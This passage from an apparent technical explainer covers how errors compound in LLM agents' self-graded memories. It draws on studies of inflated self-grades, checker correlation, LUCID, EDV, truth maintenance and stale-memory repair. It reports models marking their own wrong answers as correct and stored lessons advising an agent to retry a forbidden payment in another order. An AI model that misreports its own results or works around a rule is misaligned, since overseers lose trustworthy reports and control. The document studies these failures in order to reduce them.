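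Loops are easy for such a critic to spot because the evidence is in the log. False beliefs about the game are harder to spot, since the log mostly contains the player's own descriptions. In one run, o3 believed that the Poké Balls in the professor's laboratory were two tiles to the left of their real position. It held this belief for hundreds of actions, although the screen showed otherwise. The author thought o3's good memory made the problem worse, because it never forgot the false belief. Claude read the screen less accurately but was better at occasionally saying that its earlier claims were wrong.

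Reliable outside evidence didn't always help. The harness gave the models their location, read directly from the game's memory. The models still argued quite often that the location must be wrong, until the author added stern warnings to trust it.

Asking an agent to reconsider its answer can make it less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too much to their memories, asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by an average of 10% to 28%, depending on the memory system. In some of the benchmark's questions, a stored memory contradicts factual evidence. With the memory package mem0, 70% of answers to these questions were correct when it retrieved only the evidence, 36% when it retrieved both, and 6% when it retrieved only the memory. The three groups contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The results still suggest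 that a reviewer should look at the evidence before it sees the note.

Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the reviewer to find bugs in a patch instead of asking whether it was correct. The share of failing patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added a field to a search. The reviewer told to find bugs read further, saw that another function would drop the field from the results, and gave the change a 25% chance.

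These reviews cost about twice as much ($0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23), and their benefit depended on the model. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The GPT model lowered its estimates equally for both, so it got no better at telling them apart.

### How inflated grades gain influence

A bad grade does more damage if the agent stores it and uses it later. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study agents that save each finished task together with a grade. They define the bias of a record as

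*b* = *r* − *U*,

where *r* is the agent's grade and *U* is the true value. If 1 means correct and 0 means wrong, a wrong answer that the agent marks as correct has a bias of 1. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

The term Echo Gap refers to a store in which wrong records get inflated grades and the most inflated records are also the most influential. A record's influence is the chance that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by how much the agent trusts it. An inflated grade can raise either factor.

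Suppose an agent retrieves records with probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is a record's stored grade and *T* sets how strongly retrieval favours high grades. With *T* = 0.5, a record graded 1 is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be retrieved as one graded 0. If a store holds 90 right records and 10 wrong ones, and the grades are accurate (1 for right, 0 for wrong), wrong records make up 10/(10 + 90 × 7.4), or 1.5%, of what the agent retrieves. If the agent has graded the ten wrong records 1 as well, they make up 10%.

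Many systems retrieve records by similarity alone, so grades don't affect which ones are retrieved. But if the agent sees the grades, it may still rely more on records marked as successes. If it gives a marked success four times the weight of a marked failure, a failure wrongly marked as a success will have four times the influence it should. If grades also affect retrieval, the two factors multiply.

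Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent has to turn into database queries, to measure the effect of trust. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past tasks with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored it. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved records was a wrong answer marked correct, and 61% when all four were.

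The error rate also rose in this way within the easy, medium and hard groups of questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the rise. But similar questions may share a trap, so an agent that failed on the four most similar questions might well fail on the next one even if it couldn't read its old answers.

### The write-back equation

To describe the whole loop, Asadolahi and colleagues let *p* be the share of trusted records (those marked as correct) that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

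*e* = *e*₀ + *κp*,

where *e*₀ is the error rate with clean memories and *κ* measures how much wrong memories raise it. The agent then marks a wrong answer as correct with probability *ℓ* and a right one with probability *s*. Among the new records it trusts, the wrong share is therefore

*q* = *eℓ* / (*eℓ* + (1 − *e*)*s*).

On BIRD they measured *e*₀ = 0.32, *κ* = 0.38, *ℓ* = 0.76 and *s* = 0.90. If the agent starts with clean memories, then

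*q* = (0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 0.243/0.855 ≈ 28.4%.

Putting this result back in as the new *p* gives the next row of the table, and so on.

| Trusted records that are wrong | Error rate on new tasks | New trusted records that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| 28.4% | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| 38.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 42.5% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| 44.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |

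In the last row the store no longer changes. The predicted 45% is close to the 42% that Asadolahi and colleagues observed, and well above the 28% that the equation gives without feedback. For an agent with *κ* = 0.6 and the other values unchanged, the wrong share would settle at 72%, and from *κ* = 0.68 the agent would eventually get everything wrong.

The close match is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. On the same benchmark, an agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same lenient grader had judged its answers, about 43% of those it marked as correct would have been wrong, which is also close to 42%. The much lower figure of 28% assumes a normal error rate of 32%, which was the rate on questions with clean retrieved records, and those questions may have been easier. The BIRD results therefore establish that self-grading lets many errors into a store, but not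 that reading the store caused many more.

### Why a checker's errors should be independent

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If they miss the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed. When their misses are partly correlated, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16 × the correlation. Asadolahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the errors of two GPT-5.4 models, which would give 15%.

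They formalize this by requiring that a useful checker's score *V* for a record correlate strongly with the record's true value *U*, and that its error *ν* = *V* − *U* correlate little with the agent's bias *b*.

The reason is easiest to see in a repair that moves every stored grade halfway towards the checker's score. Write the checker's error as *ν* = *βb* + *η*, where *βb* is the part that copies the agent's bias and *η* is unrelated to it. The variance of the bias that remains is then

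((1 + *β*)/2)² × Var(*b*) + Var(*η*)/4.

Suppose Var(*b*) is 1 and Var(*η*) is 0.25. A checker that copies none of the bias (*β* = 0) reduces the variance to 0.31. One that copies most of it (*β* = 0.8) reduces the variance only to 0.87, and one that copies all of it (*β* = 1) raises the variance to 1.06.

Asadolahi and colleagues compared several checkers on a store of 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. They used each checker to lower suspicious grades, then measured how well the corrected grades correlated with the truth. Before any correction, the correlation was 0.22.

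| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Match after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved from outside | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku, told to attack the answer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
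| Claude Haiku, answering repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

Models from another company were hardly better than Haiku at judging its answers, and averaging their judgments didn't help because they made many of the same errors. When all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The questions were unusually hard, since only 15 of the 144 answers Haiku had marked correct really were. On easier material, a stronger model would probably be a better judge. The consistency gate is an extreme case of a checker that shares the agent's errors. It compared new answers with the agent's old ones, so it rejected corrections once most of a store was false.

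### The LUCID correction

On BIRD, the agent can get independent evidence by running its queries. A method called LUCID flags a record if

- the query failed, timed out or gave different results when repeated
- it returned nothing although the question called for an answer
- it searched for a name that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another record

LUCID then changes the record's mark from correct to wrong and leaves its contents alone. This takes no extra calls to the model. About 90% of the flagged records were wrong, compared with 46% of all records, but many wrong records went unflagged.

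A detector that misses many errors can still help if its flags are usually right. If correcting a bad mark gains *g* on average and spoiling a good one loses *h*, flagging helps when the fraction of flags that are right is more than *h*/(*g* + *h*). That threshold is one half if the gain and the loss are equal.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
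| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The two runs presented the questions in different orders. In both, LUCID's lead over self-graded memory was larger than chance would explain, but it ranged from 1.9 to 3.9 points, so two runs give only a rough idea of its size. Because the agents were otherwise identical, this comparison is better evidence that false marks do harm than the match with the write-back equation is. LUCID uses its checks only to relabel records. Letting the agent rewrite a failed query before answering might help more.

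### Review by different models before storage

*Beyond Self-Reflection* uses the term "Self-Confirmation Trap" for cases where an agent's review turns a mistake into advice, such as a recommendation to retry a forbidden payment in a different order. The term doesn't cover new errors that the model introduces while writing the lesson.

The paper's method, EDV (Execute–Distill–Verify), uses three different models. Two of them each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four trajectories, the rules and the tools' responses, and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, which is added to the store only if both approve.

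When one agent reflected on its own attempt, 22% of its stored lessons contained a trap, compared with 5% under EDV. Human annotators judged the lessons without knowing which method had produced each one. The lessons came from customer service tasks in which at least one attempt had failed.

The votes also let us test whether the two reviewers missed errors independently. One let through 40% of the wrong lessons proposed, and the other 32%. If their misses were independent, both would let through 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8%. The actual figure was 12%, so they missed largely different errors, unlike the GPT models that judged Haiku's answers. The reviewers came from different developers, but having rules and tool responses to check the lessons against may matter more.

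The unanimous vote raised the share of correct lessons from 80% to 96.5%, but it also rejected 18% of the good ones. Most of the improvement in task performance came before the vote. On the customer service tasks, the success rate was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with EDV's lessons before the vote, and 88.6% after it. Comparing several attempts at the same task seems to have helped more than reviewing the resulting lessons.

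Some wrong lessons still got through, and such lessons can make repeated errors more likely. In 60 runs on selected tasks where the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, it repeated the error half the time, compared with 30% of runs when the researchers removed the lesson and 20% when they corrected it. The researchers warn that different models can share errors, and that a reviewer who took part in the task may keep its original misconception. The vote also relies on existing evidence, so nobody tests the lesson before storing it.

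### When self-graded memory helps

Memory that an agent builds by grading its own work often helps. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model judge, without seeing the correct answer, whether each of its attempts had succeeded, and then draw lessons from both successes and failures. On WebArena's realistic websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On software problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%.

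The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet success on those tasks rose from 39.0% to 49.7%. A wrong verdict doesn't necessarily produce a bad lesson. Advice to use the site's search filters, for example, may be sound even if the attempt it came from failed.

Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality. They found similar success rates at accuracies between 70% and 90%, and the best results with a perfect judge. But they simulated imperfect judges by flipping correct verdicts at random, so the judges' errors were unrelated to the agent's own. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates random mistakes, but not how well it tolerates a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

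Asadolahi and colleagues consider these gains consistent with their own results. In their view, self-graded memory helps when answers that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when answers can look right but be wrong. A web page, for example, often shows whether an order went through, whereas a database query can run without errors and return a plausible number that answers a different question. Even on BIRD, self-graded memory beat no memory by 1.6 points, so the inflated grades reduced its benefit but did not eliminate it.

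The benefit may also shrink as the agent reads more of its own lessons. When *Beyond Self-Reflection* tested ReasoningBank with another model, one retrieved lesson raised the success rate from 78.1% to 82.5%, but with three lessons it was only 79.3%. With EDV's lessons, the success rate rose from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. Either wrong or irrelevant advice could explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

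## Removing a false note and what was built on it

By the time a person or an agent identifies a false note, the agent using it may have drawn further conclusions from it and stored those too. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may also have copied the same information into summaries, caches and the lists of numbers it uses for retrieval, so deleting the original record may not be enough.

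### Four notes that rest on one another

Suppose the agent that uploads reports to a client's website stores four notes over several weeks, inferring each from the one before:

1. The client's site has a 25 MB upload limit.
2. The 40 MB Leeds report has to go up in two parts.
3. Large reports reach this client in parts, so they need instructions for joining them.
4. Allow an extra half hour for each large report, to split the file and write the instructions.

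A person learns that the site has no such limit and deletes note 1. When the next large report is due, the agent reads the other three notes. None of them mentions a limit, but a limit is the most obvious reason for the splitting. The agent will probably split the file again, and it may write note 1 again. Its logs of split uploads could also lead it to the same conclusion. Searching the store for "25 MB" would not find any of the remaining notes.

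Deleting everything about uploads to this client would remove the error, but it would also remove the address of the login page and anything else the agent had correctly noted about the site.

### Truth maintenance systems

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI*, Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system records a justification for each belief and labels the belief IN if the system currently accepts it or OUT if it doesn't. When a justification fails, the system relabels the beliefs that depend on it.

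Under the basic rule, a belief is IN if it has at least one justification whose premises are all IN. In the upload example, note 1 goes OUT when the person rejects it. Note 2 then has no valid justification, so it goes OUT too, followed by notes 3 and 4. The system can do this without interpreting the notes, because it only follows the links between them.

Suppose the client had also asked for large reports in parts, so that two people could review them at once. Note 3 would have a second justification. Note 2 would still go OUT, but notes 3 and 4 would stay IN. A system that withdrew every note derived from note 1 would lose two sound notes. StateGraph, a memory system described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), therefore looks for alternative support before it revises a memory. It can still make errors in identifying which memories depend on which.

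### What free-text notes would need

A truth maintenance system works on separate statements with explicit justifications, but an agent's notes are prose, and one sentence may contain several claims with different reasons. To apply Doyle's method, the agent would have to split its notes into single claims and record what each one depends on. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, object, version and reason behind each claim, and any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved.

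The agent would also have to recognise when new information undermines an old premise, even if the two share no words, without discarding every note on the same subject. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one, but a user talking about train travel does not invalidate an existing itinerary. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model call to propose many possible invalidations and another to compare each with the original observations. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so they may miss some dependencies.

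Missing links are the main weakness of the approach. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier for conversations that finds every claim recorded as depending on a withdrawn premise and leaves other claims in place. It can't find dependents that nobody recorded. *MemTX* (2026) lists the same limitation of its own repair method and adds that some actions are irreversible. For example, correcting an agent's memory won't recover a refund it paid because of a false belief.

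### Whether models notice that a memory is out of date

No repair can begin until the agent notices that something is wrong. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it directly. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed the two remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question:

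- a direct one, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- one with a false premise, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
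| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Models often identified a memory as out of date when asked about it directly, but answered as if it were still true when a question assumed it was. They also did worse when the change affected the memory indirectly, as the broken leg does. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly when both remarks concerned the same fact, but 69% when one fact affected another. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the best current models may do better.

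CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives and marks them as stale before anyone asks a question. GPT-4o mini did far better with CUPMem than with existing memory packages, the best of which, LightMem, scored 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's top three search results included the old memory 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. LightMem therefore often found the old memory, and its main failure was in not recognising that the new evidence made it outdated.

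### Memories that record their reasons

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested dependency records with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In its benchmark, FALLOUT, an agent publishes items such as software libraries and research papers for a user. The agent uses a tool to check whether an item is fit to publish, and can remember the results to avoid repeating checks. An item passes only if it has no fault of its own and everything it depends on also passes.

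In one history, the agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library uses a model that relies on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent retrieves the old result and goes ahead. The record was true when the agent wrote it and became stale later, but the repair is the same as in the upload example, because the agent has to find everything that depended on the failed premise.

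The Tether method adds one field to each passing result, listing the exact versions of the items it rests on. The agent writes this list when it records the result, while its reasons are still available. Before the agent reads the result again, ordinary software follows the links through the whole store. If anything in that chain has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the agent the result as unsettled, and the agent can check the item again.

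| Memory | Failing items published, if the fault was upstream | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti, two other memory packages, were fairly safe mainly because the agent kept rechecking items. In a smaller test, the researchers told the agent to rely on its memory, and it published 37% of such failing items with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

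Tether works out which results to withdraw each time the agent reads its memory, and never stores the withdrawals. When the researchers changed it to store them, the share of failing items the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. With the withdrawals stored, the model read the changed values when it updated its memory, and more often left failed items marked as passing. Even a correct repair can therefore cause new errors if the model reads it when next rewriting its memory.

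The main results depend on the user stating what an item is based on in the same message that asks for the check. When the user did this, Tether recorded 99.8% of the links. When the user gave this information in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84% of the links, and the agent published 9.4% of the failing items. When the user gave it in a later session, Tether recorded 66% of the links, and the agent published 22.1% of the failing items. In these tests, the agent published 1 of 370 failing items when all the links were present, and 40 of 81 when one was missing.

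Links also don't help if the agent never records the original failure. The researchers replayed 24 real security advisories for software libraries. When the user mentioned an advisory and its range of affected versions only in passing, the agent published about two thirds of the directly affected versions, with or without links.

FALLOUT is also tidier than most agents' notes, because every item has a name and a version number, and the checking tool is always right. An agent that notes "allow an extra half hour" has no version number for the reason behind it.

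*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from an invalid source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and returns only the versions that pass validation. With complete records of what influenced what, this reduced the agent's exposure to invalid memories to zero, from a range of 69.8% to 94.3%. That drop is almost automatic when the method withdraws every recorded dependent, so the recovery rate is more informative. The method recovered 91% to 94% of the valid memories that repairing everything would have recovered, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

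PACMI, the system by Wang, Liu and colleagues, made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But the researchers supplied its links by hand. The links also contributed less than this comparison suggests. Without the step of following them, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each case had only six older memories, so the model usually had access to the relevant ones without following the links. A separate check for questions with outdated premises contributed more.

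### When rereading the sources is cheaper

If the original sources still exist, an agent can discard its conclusions and read the sources again. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) tested two small models on hospital records. In a typical case, an agent lists a patient's medication, and then the pharmacy withdraws one of its records as misfiled. The paper compares rebuilding all the agent's notes, repairing only those that depended on the withdrawn record, and keeping no notes but rereading the current records each time.

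Repairing only the affected notes took a fifth to a tenth of the tokens that rebuilding did. But when the tokens for writing and using the notes were included, this approach took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading. The records were only a few hundred tokens long. When Chu lengthened them to about 10,000 tokens, after 2 to 14 uses keeping notes took fewer tokens than rereading everything, partly because the models cut off some of the notes they were extracting. Rereading only the relevant sources took even fewer.

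None of Chu's methods listed a withdrawn drug in 288 uses, because each was designed to remove the record and everything that depended on it. Existing products may be less thorough. Chu cites a 2026 test by Shen and colleagues in which none of five memory systems enforced such withdrawals in every case.

### Judging stored records by later results

An agent without a record of its reasons can still learn which memories to remove by checking what happens after it uses them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save completed tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, which the researchers call experience-following. This helps if the stored output was good, but the agent also copies mistakes and may then save the copies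 as further examples.

They tested four agents:

- RegAgent predicts the output of a hidden linear function, and succeeds if its error is at most 1.
- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path, and succeeds if the path stays close enough to a human driver's.
- CIC-IoT identifies attacks on internet-connected devices from network traffic.

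All policies started from the same correct records and differed in what they added. The fixed memory added nothing, and another policy added every completed task. Three used a language model to decide whether a task had succeeded, and the strict policy compared the output with the correct answer. For RegAgent, the researchers imitated evaluators of varying quality by accepting larger or smaller errors. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of Japanese slides about the paper, gives these success rates:

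| What the agent adds | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every task | 55.5% | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tasks approved by GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Tasks approved by GPT-4.1 mini | 65.8% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Tasks approved by GPT-4.1 mini after training on 300 examples | 67.4% | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
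| Tasks that match the correct answer | 71.0% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

All four agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. To check whether stored mistakes were the cause, the researchers also ran each policy with the correct outputs in place of the agent's own in the records it retrieved. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved every task or used a poor evaluator. Because both versions retrieved records of the same tasks, this is good evidence that stored mistakes were causing new ones.

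Experience-following also gives the agent a way to judge its records. If it tends to copy a record, the success or failure of later tasks is evidence about that record's quality, at no extra cost when something already evaluates those tasks. The researchers compared three deletion policies. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a given period. History-based deletion removes records that the agent has used more than a set number of times, if the tasks that used them went badly on average. Combined deletion removes a record that meets either condition. With the strict policy for adding records, the success rates were:

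| Deletion policy | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 38.7% | 51.0% | 85.4% |
| Periodic | 67.7% | 38.6% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| History-based | 69.8% | 42.1% | 51.8% | 89.6% |
| Combined | 66.6% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

The figure for EHRAgent without deletion differs slightly between Ida's two tables. History-based deletion helped the three agents that had realistic tasks, though it helped AgentDriver only slightly, and it slightly hurt RegAgent. Combined deletion removed up to 80% of the records and lowered RegAgent's score by more than four points, but had little effect on AgentDriver and CIC-IoT.

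History-based deletion removed some records that had passed the evaluation when the agent stored them. They came from tasks that looked similar to later ones but needed a different answer. Checking a record when the agent writes it can't catch this problem, because the record is correct for its own task.

These results depend on a reliable evaluator. When a weak model judged the tasks, deletion sometimes lowered performance because it removed good examples. Later outcomes, like tests run on a lesson before it is stored, show whether a record is useful, not whether it is true.

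### The cost of deleting true notes

Every deletion policy removes some good notes by mistake. Suppose that tasks succeed 70% of the time when the agent uses a sound record and 40% of the time when it uses a harmful one. The agent deletes a record if fewer than half of the tasks that used it succeeded. In a store of 90 sound and 10 harmful records, the expected results are:

| Uses before the agent decides | Sound records deleted | Harmful records deleted |
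|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
| 20 | 2 of 90 | 8 of 10 |

If the agent decides whether to delete a record after five uses, about two thirds of the records it deletes are sound. Waiting for 20 uses prevents most of these mistaken deletions but leaves each harmful record in place for four times as many tasks.

An outdated note can also become useful again. *Closing the Feedback Loop*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, describes this problem for agents that learn rules from changing conditions, such as market returns. Outdated rules mislead the agent if it keeps them, but if it discards them, it won't have them when the old conditions come back.

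Marking a note as inactive avoids much of this loss. In the PACMI experiments, a method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the old facts. PACMI kept the old text with a label and answered all of them correctly. An inactive note can also be reactivated if its removal was a mistake, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had no copy of the note about switches that it deleted while playing Pokémon. However, the false text stays in the store, so the retrieval software has to take the label into account.

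### What people can do

People can edit the notes, restore an earlier version of the store or start again with an empty one. To compare these options, suppose an agent writes ten notes a day. On day 21 it writes a false note, from which it later infers 12 others. Someone discovers the error at the end of day 50, when the store holds 500 notes, and needs 15 seconds to read each one.

| Repair | Reading time | Sound notes lost |
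|---|---|---|
| Read every note and correct the bad ones | about 2 hours | none |
| Follow recorded links from the false note | about 3 minutes | none |
| Restore the version from day 20 | none | 287 |
| Empty the store | none | 487 |

The first two rows assume that the person recognises every bad note and that the links are complete. Restoring an old version requires knowing when the error began, which may take some searching. The person could also read the 300 notes written since then and put back the sound ones, which would take about 75 minutes.

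Claude Tag, a product in public beta that lets teams work with Claude in shared chat channels, offers mainly the first kind of repair. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, anyone in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers about the channel and tell it to update or forget an entry. Administrators can view the memory files, but only an owner of the organisation's account can edit or delete them. The documentation doesn't mention restoring an earlier version.

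Anthropic advises users to have Claude record the fix after they correct an entry. In the upload example, Claude would replace note 1 with "The client's site has no 25 MB limit" instead of just deleting it. The agent would then have at least one note that contradicted the other three. Anthropic also recommends reviewing the list when a channel's work changes, because entries from a few weeks ago may describe a project or convention that no longer exists.

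A correction in Claude Tag may not reach every copy of an error. Claude can also read transcripts of earlier sessions in a channel, so a claim that a user has removed from memory may remain in those transcripts. Public channels share their memory across the workspace, so both a false note and its correction can affect many teams. Private channels can read this shared memory but not change it, so someone who notices an error while working in a private channel has to correct it from a public one.

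Emptying the store takes the least effort, but how much the agent loses depends on how good its notes were. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) reports that agents with a memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks, while an agent without one solved 39. If those agents had been reset, they would have failed about one more task in every five or six until they had rebuilt their memory. But Zhang and colleagues found that models that had repeatedly rewritten their own lessons sometimes did worse than with no memory at all. In those cases, a reset would help at once. Before emptying a store, its owner can check whether it helps by running a few familiar tasks with and without it.
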